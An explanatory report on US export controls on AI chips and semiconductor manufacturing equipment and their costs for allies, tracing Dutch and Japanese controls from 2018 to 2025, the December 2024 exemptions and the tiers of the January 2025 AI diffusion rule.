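# What US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment cost American allies

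## What the controls are and how they reach companies outside the United States

An export control is a rule that forbids selling or sending a listed item abroad without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules, and pressed other governments to adopt their own, to limit China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Its stated reason is military, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) names weapons design, cyber operations and mass surveillance among the uses that the controls are meant to slow.

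The controls involve other countries because no country makes an advanced chip alone. American companies design most AI processors, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and all their factories depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Allen and Goldston (2025) conclude that the American strategy cannot succeed unless other countries change their behaviour too.

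### The chips and the machines

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, the arithmetic that AI models run on. Data centres link thousands of these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. According to Allen and Goldston, TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips.

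A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS defines HBM by how much data it moves for its size, with a threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every stack in production when BIS wrote the definition exceeded that threshold, so the control covers all HBM.

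A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching machines then cut the pattern into the film, and inspection machines look for defects and measure the result. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

Lithography limits how small the circuits can be. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Immersion DUV machines, a design from the mid-2000s, use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make these. A factory without EUV can print finer details on an immersion machine by exposing one layer several times with different patterns.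 Each extra pass adds cost and more chance of error, but the method works well enough to produce some advanced chips, which is why the older machines matter so much in the disputes with allies.

Other companies make the equipment for the remaining steps. Japan's Tokyo Electron leads in the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, and it also sells etching and deposition equipment. Screen, another Japanese company, specialises in wafer-cleaning equipment. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research dominate much of deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* counted 11 types of advanced equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute when the October 2022 controls began. Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the market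 for the main lithography machines in 2019.

### From a licence to a claim on foreign goods

The controls are based on a list of items, which BIS describes by their technical properties. An exporter who wants to send a listed item to a restricted country must apply for a licence. BIS has generally reviewed applications to sell China the most advanced items under a "presumption of denial", which Allen and Goldston call a ban in practice.

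For AI chips the list needs a measure of computing power. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is the same. The speed comes from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which gives it for the H200, a later Nvidia product with the same processor and more memory.

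Nvidia responded to the controls of October 2022 with slightly weaker chips for China, which BIS judged nearly as good for training AI models. BIS therefore replaced its criteria in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and made a TPP of 4,800 the main threshold. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS (2026) loosened the policy for some chips in January 2026, moving those with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth to case-by-case review for China if the seller meets further conditions.

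Two other controls depend on the buyer and the intended use. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence, including the Chinese technology company Huawei. End-use controls require a licence for equipment going to a factory that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment would not otherwise need one. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading maker of processors. Under the 2022 rules, SMIC's factories for 14-nanometre chips could not buy even general-purpose American machines, while its factories for older 28-nanometre chips could.

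So far this is ordinary national law, binding on exports from American soil. Two tests extend it to goods made elsewhere.

Under the minimum-content test, a foreign product is subject to US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most goods bound for China, though BIS can lower it to zero for items it considers sensitive.

The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of an item's share of American parts. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is such a product. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, including testing equipment. A chip that a Taiwanese factory etched on a Lam machine may therefore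 need an American licence even if it contains no American parts. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain goods and to certain destinations or buyers, so the same chip could go to a German customer without a licence.

Since October 2022, "US persons", a term that covers both citizens and companies, have also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the goods involved have no American connection.

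### One Dutch machine

Suppose ASML assembles an immersion DUV machine in the Netherlands for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The light source comes from ASML's plant in San Diego, and controlled American parts make up, say, 15 percent of the machine's value.

ASML's machine leaves from a Dutch port, so the rules for exports from the United States do not apply. Its US content, at 15 percent, is also below the general threshold of 25 percent. But the machine contains chips, and since BIS tightened its equipment rules in December 2024, a single chip can be enough to bring a machine under US jurisdiction. For specified equipment and buyers, the content threshold is zero if the machine contains a US-origin chip. Under the foreign direct product rule, exporters must also start by presuming that any chip, wherever it was made, passed through at least one American tool. Allen and Goldston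 take this to mean that effectively all chips count as American. On that reading, ASML's machine is now under US jurisdiction, and would be even if its light source came from Germany.

ASML nonetheless needs no American licence, because BIS exempted this equipment when it is shipped from any of 33 listed countries by a company with no Chinese parent. The Netherlands and Japan are on the list, so ASML applies to the Dutch government for a licence instead. South Korea is not on it, so a South Korean toolmaker selling a comparable machine could need permission from Washington. Because the exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from, ASML could lose it by shipping the same machine from a warehouse in Singapore.

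According to the Japanese company Timewell, as of October 2026 the equipment rules exempt shipments from Japan, but the rule for advanced AI chips and two of the rules tied to the Entity List do not. BIS wrote one of those two Entity List rules for Huawei.

### Why US officials want allies to write their own rules

With a claim this broad, BIS could in principle license Dutch and Japanese machines itself. US officials have mostly preferred to persuade the two governments to do it, mainly because of the risk of backfilling, in which a foreign company takes over the sales that a control forbids to its competitors. CSIS describes how this could have happened after October 2022. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of the niches that American toolmakers dominate, since entering them would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share. Removing American competitors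 from the Chinese market made entry more attractive. CSIS judged that China alone would probably need decades to replace the American equipment, but with Dutch or Japanese help might need only a year or two. The incentive is plausible, but CSIS offers no model behind those figures, and they are best read as an informed guess.

The foreign direct product rule is a weak long-term answer to backfilling because it applies only while foreign machines depend on American technology, and every use of it gives foreign engineers a reason to design machines without that technology. The rule is also harder to enforce than an ally's own export controls. Dutch customs officers can stop a machine at a Dutch port, but BIS officials mostly have to threaten the seller with penalties after the machine ships.

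Most of the allies' own export control laws are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on goods with both civilian and military uses. Every member, including Russia, must consent to any addition to its control list. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which excludes immersion DUV machines because they use exactly 193. The list's other criterion, a formula for the smallest printable feature, does not account for repeated exposures. A government that wants to control these machines therefore has to act on its own authority.

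Allied governments usually have the legal power to impose their own controls. EU law lets a member state add items to its national list for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government has done so. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade act. South Korea amended its law in August 2024 so that it could follow controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but by March 2025 it had not used the new power on chipmaking equipment. This comparison, drawn from Allen and Goldston, shows the gaps in areas other than legal power in early 2025.

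| | Goods on a national list | Named buyers | End uses | Servicing and other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including many foreign-made goods | Entity List | Weapons; advanced chip production | Weapons; advanced chip production |
| Netherlands | Yes | Only through sanctions | Weapons, other military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons and some military uses |
| Japan | Yes | Weapons-related buyers | Weapons-related | Weapons-related |
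| South Korea | Yes, but unused for chipmaking equipment | Buyers under UN sanctions | Weapons-related | Weapons-related |

A Dutch minister cannot simply name a Chinese chipmaker and forbid all sales to it, as BIS can. An allied government can partly control servicing, the repairs and updates that keep installed machines running, by requiring licences for the spare parts and software an engineer needs. None of the three allies has anything like the foreign direct product rule. For example, after Japan began requiring licences in 2019 for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries and continued selling.

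American toolmakers have a grievance about the gap between US and allied controls. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. People disagree about how much of this gap remains because the allies lack the legal powers to close it, and how much because they don't want to. Allen and Goldston argue that missing powers don't fully explain it, because the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their machines under existing laws.

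### Five kinds of burden

The most visible burden for allies is lost sales. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, so even a narrow control can affect a large line of business.

Licensing causes delay and uncertainty even when the license is granted. A company has to classify each machine, investigate the buyer and wait for a decision. A customer who cannot count on delivery or spare parts may turn to a Chinese supplier. The rules can also be unclear, and an exporter unsure whether its country's controls qualify it for an exemption has to ask BIS for an opinion.

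Limits on chip sales affect a different group, the allied countries that want to buy AI processors for their own data centres. In January 2025 the European Commission objected to new American limits on these purchases, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Chinese retaliation can hit industries unrelated to chips. As early as March 2022, China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned of consequences if the Dutch aligned with Washington.

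The remaining burden, allies' loss of say over trade policy, is the hardest to measure in money. BIS can shorten its list of exempt countries by amending a regulation, and Dutch and Japanese voters have no part in that decision. A country outside the list can escape the American equipment licence by adopting "equivalent" controls, which means listing the same item and applying the same licensing policy. A government that lists the machine but judges each sale on its merits does not qualify if BIS would presume denial. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would go further and set allies a deadline to match American equipment controls.

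## 2018 to 2024: the Netherlands and Japan restrict their own chipmaking machines

The United States began trying to make allies match its equipment controls after the Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC. The machine never reached China, and over the next six years the Netherlands and Japan also restricted much older equipment.

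### The EUV licence

The fullest account of the American response is a January 2020 Reuters report, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which draws on people familiar with the talks. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American parts exceeded the 25 percent threshold. One source said they fell short. By late 2019 the department was considering a lower threshold for some goods, but it had no legal power to block this sale.

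The United States could therefore only try to persuade the Dutch government. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. On a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology.

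The Dutch government already had the power to block the shipment. EUV equipment is on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship the machine, and its licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. The government let the usual eight-week renewal period pass without issuing another. It announced no ban and gave no public reason. CSIS dates the end of Dutch EUV licences for China to 2019. ASML could still sell its older machines there.

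The sequence of events suggests that US pressure worked, although the public record cannot prove it. ASML rejected that interpretation at the time, but its spokeswoman said only that the government was still processing a renewal request (South China Morning Post, *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*). This is a weak denial because it does not explain why the application had stalled. China was also lobbying, in favour of the sale, according to the trade-controls journal WorldECR (2020). The Dutch foreign ministry maintained that it had sovereign discretion over such licences.

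On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a separate framework for judging exports of chip technology, and informed parliament in confidence. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher set out its contents two years later in a public letter, the *Wapenexportbeleid* ("arms export policy") of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (2022). The framework has three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The cabinet adopted it almost two years before the United States restricted its own toolmakers on a large scale, which matters in judging whether the Dutch were coerced.

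### Why the United States acted first in October 2022

The American rules of 7 October 2022 were aimed at China's ability to make chips above a certain level. BIS drew the line at 16 nanometres or below for logic chips, the family that includes AI processors. For DRAM, the working memory of a computer, the line was 18 nanometres or below, and for NAND, which stores data permanently, it was 128 layers or more. (The nanometre figures are industry labels for generations of technology.)

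Any factory in China needed a licence for the 11 types of equipment used only for such advanced production. BIS would normally refuse licences to Chinese-owned factories but would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. It soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations. The restrictions also covered components and expert advice, because a factory might otherwise buy the parts and assemble the machine itself.

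CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted before its allies had agreed to anything. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so they would have acquired more machines with every month of negotiation. US officials also wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were spared. CSIS calls the decision a major diplomatic gamble, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the sales that American companies lost.

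In April 2023 CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit that advises companies on export controls, gave the trade ministry its view in *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). It described the American move as abrupt and argued that the broad use of the foreign direct product rule put pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japanese companies had to establish whether each product depended on American tools or software, often with the help of American law firms, and they paid for this work even when the answer was no. Meanwhile American toolmakers, under restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese rivals did not face, had begun to suspect those rivals of taking their customers.

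CISTEC thought all this could have been avoided. The G7 countries had coordinated their controls on Russia beforehand, and the United States had exempted 38 countries with similar controls from its direct product rule. CISTEC asked for the same arrangement on chips. The Dutch government was milder in public. In a December 2022 letter, Schreinemacher called the American measures unilateral and noted that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff.

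### The understanding of January 2023

On 12 December 2022 the newspaper *Financieel Dagblad* reported that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict chip technology for China. Two members of parliament asked whether this was true. Schreinemacher and the foreign minister replied on 20 December that there was no change of policy at that moment and that the Netherlands made its own assessment (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66) aan de Ministers*, 2022). By late January the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had a deal.

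None of the three governments published a text of the agreement, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word because details remained open. CSIS reconstructed the terms from the structure of the industry, the October rules and Dutch law. Its sources confirmed that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and prevent sales of substitutes for the American equipment that China could no longer buy. CSIS inferred that the lithography restrictions would start at immersion DUV machines. The Dutch rules that followed largely support this inference, although they at first covered only the more precise immersion models.

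The secrecy was probably meant to give China less reason to retaliate. But when US officials later complained about servicing, no public text showed whether the allies had ever promised to stop it.

### The Dutch rules, machine by machine

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls in a letter on 8 March 2023, eleven weeks after denying that a change was at issue (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). The minister wrote that the government would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list but expected Russia to block any proposal. The minister added that the Netherlands would submit one anyway and write a national list in the meantime. The letter did not mention China, the United States or Japan.

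The list took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers several deposition tools, a business of the Dutch company ASM International, as well as lithography machines. For lithography, the government gazette's text, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), sets two tests. One is a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print, which must come to 45 nanometres or less:

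smallest feature = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With light of 193 nanometres, a machine meets the test if its numerical aperture is at least

193 × 0.25 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.07

This value cannot exceed 1 in air, so only machines that print through water qualify. The constant of 0.25 is therefore low enough to cover immersion machines, which the Wassenaar criteria do not control.

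The other test is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one already printed. A factory that builds up fine details through repeated exposures needs accurate overlay because a small misalignment between passes can ruin the circuit. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. In September 2024 the government extended the requirement to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres.

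| ASML machines | Overlay | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Not the deciding test | Dutch licence under the Wassenaar list; none granted for China since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch licence since 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | US licence for some advanced Chinese factories under the rules of October 2023; Dutch licence since 7 September 2024 |

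Dutch ministers have often said that a licence requirement is not a ban. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards, with one-off administrative costs to companies of between €188,000 and €334,000, not counting lost orders. It could also revoke a licence after granting it. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January 2024, reported that the government had partly revoked the company's licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

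In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export controls to ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. Since October 2023 ASML had needed American permission to send them to certain advanced Chinese factories. The American requirement does not apply when the exporting country has its own export controls on the machine, so the extension moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever cited security and said technological advances had increased the risks of exporting these machines. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), by contrast, called the extension a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances.

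The machines can help make advanced chips, as Klever said, but the new rule was also the only way for the Dutch government to regain control over licences for Dutch goods. The Dutch requirement covers more destinations than the American one it displaced, because it applies everywhere outside the EU, but the government expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

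Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced its list on 31 March 2023. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect two months later, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The list added 23 types of equipment, used across most of a chip factory, to the ten that Japan already controlled. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) sorts them by manufacturing step: eleven types deposit films, four relate to lithography, three clean wafers, three etch, one treats wafers with heat and one inspects the masks that carry the pattern for EUV machines.

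The lithography group includes immersion machines, defined by the same formula and 45-nanometre limit as in the Dutch rule. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) gives a translation of the draft that contains no overlay test. Under that wording, Japan's control covered older types of immersion machine more than a year before the Netherlands restricted its own.

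Japan also went further than the United States had on deposition equipment. According to CISTEC's comparison, one of Japan's eleven deposition items covered at least 95 percent of the deposition equipment on the American list of October 2022, and the other ten had no counterpart there. This supports trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura's claim that Japan was not simply following the United States. But the lists might also have differed because the United States wanted each ally to control the equipment in which that ally's companies were strong.

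When asked whether the measure was directed at China, Nishimura said that it covered exports to all regions and that Japan had no particular country in mind (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). The legal design helps explain this answer. Japan's 1949 trade act allows controls to protect international peace and security, and METI presented the list as a supplement to Wassenaar, which lists goods rather than adversaries. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment* also gives a diplomatic motive, which is that leaving China unnamed probably made retaliation less likely. The Dutch government also called its policy country-neutral.

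Japan could still treat China differently without naming it. Exporters to 42 countries and territories, including South Korea and Taiwan, can use bulk licences that cover many shipments. These licences are not available for exports to about 160 other countries, including China. An exporter to China needs either a licence limited to one customer with which it has a continuing relationship or separate permission for each shipment.

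CISTEC welcomed the use of a list, which it found clearer than the American end-use rules, but it was uneasy about the official explanation. Much of the listed equipment used technology that was five or six years old and had been on sale worldwide without a licence, and exporters wanted to know what had changed. CISTEC suggested that the government had tried so hard to deny following the Americans that the measure looked purely national, when it was meant to start a joint system. It also doubted that a toolmaker could find out whether a Chinese customer's chips would end up in military systems, and asked the government to name the buyers it was worried about.

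### The dispute over servicing in 2024

By 2024 US officials considered the allied rules too weak. Chinese companies had stockpiled equipment before the controls took effect, and SMIC had used older machines to make 7-nanometre chips, well beyond the limit the United States had set in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron were still selling less advanced tools in China and servicing those already there, which American companies could no longer do at advanced factories without a licence.

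A government that bans servicing can reduce the output of machines sold years earlier. That appeals to people who want to slow China's factories, but companies have promised their customers support. In its April 2023 comments, CISTEC had warned that a blanket refusal of parts for delivered machines would seriously harm Japanese companies, and had asked METI to coordinate with the Dutch.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States was considering tougher restrictions against ASML and Tokyo Electron. According to an opinion article that collected the reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, the United States might apply the foreign direct product rule to machines containing even tiny amounts of American technology unless Japan and the Netherlands tightened their restrictions. ASML's shares fell 11 percent on their worst trading day since March 2020, which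 cut the company's market value by $46.7 billion. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 7.5 percent. American companies' shares also fell, by 7.8 percent at Applied Materials and 6.6 percent at Nvidia. ASML and Tokyo Electron recovered after further reports that the administration might exempt them, so the falls reflect how seriously investors took the threat but are a poor measure of lasting damage.

CEPA describes both governments as furious. Unnamed Japanese officials said that Japan would not comply, although Japan normally keeps such disagreements private. The Netherlands could ask the EU to use an untested law that permits countermeasures such as tariffs. The two governments were angry because they had believed that the United States wanted to restrict specific cutting-edge technology, and now feared that it wanted ASML and Tokyo Electron out of China altogether. CEPA's author opposed the threat,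 and the article relies on other outlets' reporting, so its account of the mood is less reliable than its share price figures.

In October 2024, Klever explained the Dutch position on servicing in written answers to Volt, a small pro-European party, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024). The licence requirement already covered specially designed parts, software and technology, and the September extension added those for the older immersion machines. The government would judge each application by the goods, the stated use and the user. It could therefore stop servicing by refusing licences, but it had not committed to doing so.

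In the questions, the Volt member, Dassen, argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only in combination with very advanced American etching technology. He said American companies had kept exporting that technology after the Dutch stopped EUV shipments, and that the United States restricted it in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had pressed for equal treatment. Klever, the minister, would not discuss talks with foreign partners. She did not say whether the United States had offered anything in return for the Dutch rules, and left it to ASML to explain what the rules meant for its business.

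### The exemptions of December 2024

BIS settled the dispute for the time being with two rules on 2 December 2024. The new equipment rule applied a single-chip test to foreign-made machines, and a second rule covered a wider range of equipment going to certain Chinese chip factories on the Entity List. Both exempted shipments from the same 33 countries. The United States had therefore put its July threat into law while exempting the Netherlands and Japan, which had objected to it most.

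The exempt countries are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt, although all five take part in the equipment industry. South Korea's absence is surprising because reports CEPA collected in July had listed it with the Netherlands and Japan as countries the United States would exempt.

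BIS seems to have rewarded countries for aligning with US controls. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had restricted their own machines, but not South Korea, which had yet to do so. BIS also offers unlisted countries an exemption if they adopt equivalent controls, which supports this reading.

Alignment cannot explain most of the list, however. Iceland and Luxembourg have no comparable machines to restrict. Schreinemacher had told the Dutch parliament in 2023 that many EU states would see no immediate reason to copy the Dutch requirement, because so few countries make this equipment. Taiwan had publicly promised from the beginning to support enforcement of the American direct product rule, but it received no exemption. The list corresponds more closely to an older BIS grouping of 37 trusted countries, with Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey removed. BIS seems to have started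 from its usual partners, and alignment may explain why it removed South Korea.

Even for the Netherlands and Japan, a reward is hard to distinguish from a concession. The two allies with the strictest controls also made the machines that were hardest to replace, and they had objected most loudly. South Korea, which CSIS had called a small but sophisticated equipment producer, had less to bargain with. All three countries would have fared the same whether the list was based on merit or bargaining power.

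### Own interest or coercion

There is good evidence that both governments had their own reasons for restricting exports. The Dutch framework of 2020 includes national aims, such as preserving Dutch technological leadership. CISTEC reports that a Japanese government advisory council recommended in June 2021 that the small number of countries with sensitive technology and shared policy goals control it together. Both the framework and the recommendation came before the American rules of October 2022. The military argument is also reasonable on its face, since advanced chips are used in weapons and a country that is one of the few suppliers of the machines that make them has reason to ask where those machines end up.

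The case that the United States coerced its allies rests mainly on timing. The Dutch framework followed the EUV affair, so it may itself have been a response to American pressure. For two years it led to no control on immersion machines. In December 2022 Dutch ministers said that no change was at issue, but by March 2023 they had announced one. Japan's list covered equipment that its companies had been free to sell for years. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted a control that the United States was already applying to Dutch goods. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". Yet he also described the two countries as aligned on China policy.

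Both of Schoof's statements can be true. American pressure explains the timing of the allies' controls well but their content less well, because both governments kept case-by-case licensing, declined to name China and, in Japan's case, listed equipment that the United States had not. Without the pressure, the Netherlands would probably have kept selling its best immersion machines to China for some time after 2023, though it might have restricted them eventually. The governments have kept their talks confidential, so this is an inference from dates and legal texts.

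US pressure also gained a legal basis. In 2019 US officials had an intelligence report but no legal authority over the machine. Five years later, a US rule could cover almost any machine containing a chip, and the Netherlands and Japan were exempt only because BIS had put them on a list.

### New Dutch controls and an American complaint in 2025

Six weeks after the BIS rule, the Dutch government extended its own list again, with effect from 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) added cleaning tools, more types of deposition equipment, and software that optimises the patterns on lithography masks. It also added measuring systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and others that check alignment to within half a nanometre. Without the controls on measuring systems, a Dutch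 supplier might have taken sales that the American company KLA had lost.

Another addition concerns machines already in Chinese factories. Equipment designed to raise the output of a controlled immersion machine by as little as 1 percent now needs a licence, because such upgrades can add capacity without the sale of a new machine. The government judges ordinary repairs case by case. It cited the latest technological insights and public security as reasons for the whole package, and revised the list again in November 2025.

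The new administration in Washington was still not satisfied. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not undermine American controls by backfilling. Van Gerven (2025), an editor at the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, points out in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that Kessler did not specify which sales he objected to. He suggests that the complaint might concern servicing, which the Netherlands reportedly still allowed.

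If so, "backfilling" was an imprecise word for it. No American company makes lithography machines of this kind, so ASML takes no business from an American rival when it repairs one. The term suits Tokyo Electron better, since it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. The distinction mattered to the allies because they could answer a complaint about backfilling by controlling the same goods as the United States, but to answer one about servicing, their companies would have to stop maintaining machines they had already sold. Kessler did not say which he meant, and warned that the United States would act alone if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not follow its lead.

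## January 2025: how the AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers

The equipment rules of December 2024 mainly affected countries that make chipmaking machines. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule for countries that buy AI chips, which is most of the world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. It gave exporters until 15 May to comply, but they never had to. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it, though BIS was still amending one of its paragraphs in January 2026.

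Before the rule, a data centre in Warsaw or Mumbai could buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. BIS now required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, so that a processor made in Taiwan came under US jurisdiction even when its buyer was German. The rule did not cover chips below a performance threshold, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives Nvidia's H20 as an example.

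### The three groups of countries

Commentators called the rule's three groups of countries tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could buy unlimited chips for use in those countries, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the largest AI models. If a buyer received chips totaling 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

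The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Little changed for these places, because BIS already presumed it would refuse license applications for exports there. The second tier was every country not in the first or third, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states, 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32.

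A company's tier depended on the location of its ultimate parent as well as its own. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* uses the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner is Chinese. Under the rule's text, BIS would by default deny licenses to export AI chips to such a company, even in Sweden.

BIS stated two criteria for the first tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, the resale or smuggling of technology to forbidden users. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests the United States shares with its allies. The rule contains no assessment of any country against these criteria and no procedure for moving up from the second tier.

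Outsiders therefore had to guess how Washington chose the 18 countries. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for CSIS, Harithas (2025) suggests that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own, and that it saw parts of Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) instead describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China.

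Neither reading fits well with the list of countries that BIS had exempted from its equipment rules six weeks earlier. BIS put 17 of those 33 countries in the second tier, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. It put South Korea and Taiwan, which it had left off the equipment list, in the first. BIS was thus willing to let Poland license exports of chipmaking machines, but not to let it buy unlimited chips. The two lists served different purposes, and capping Taiwan's purchases of chips it manufactures itself would have made little sense. But BIS did not explain why it treated countries such as Poland differently on the two lists.

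### How a second-tier buyer could get chips

BIS wrote its limits in TPP, which few buyers think in. Dividing by the TPP of an H100, about 15,832, turns them into chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

That national cap is the best-known number in the rule. Buyers could also obtain chips in several other ways, most of which did not count against the cap.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Counts against the national cap? |
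|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country for 2025 to 2027 | Up to about 99,800 | Yes |
| National authorisation for a company | 633 million at first, 5.064 billion by 2027, per company per country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
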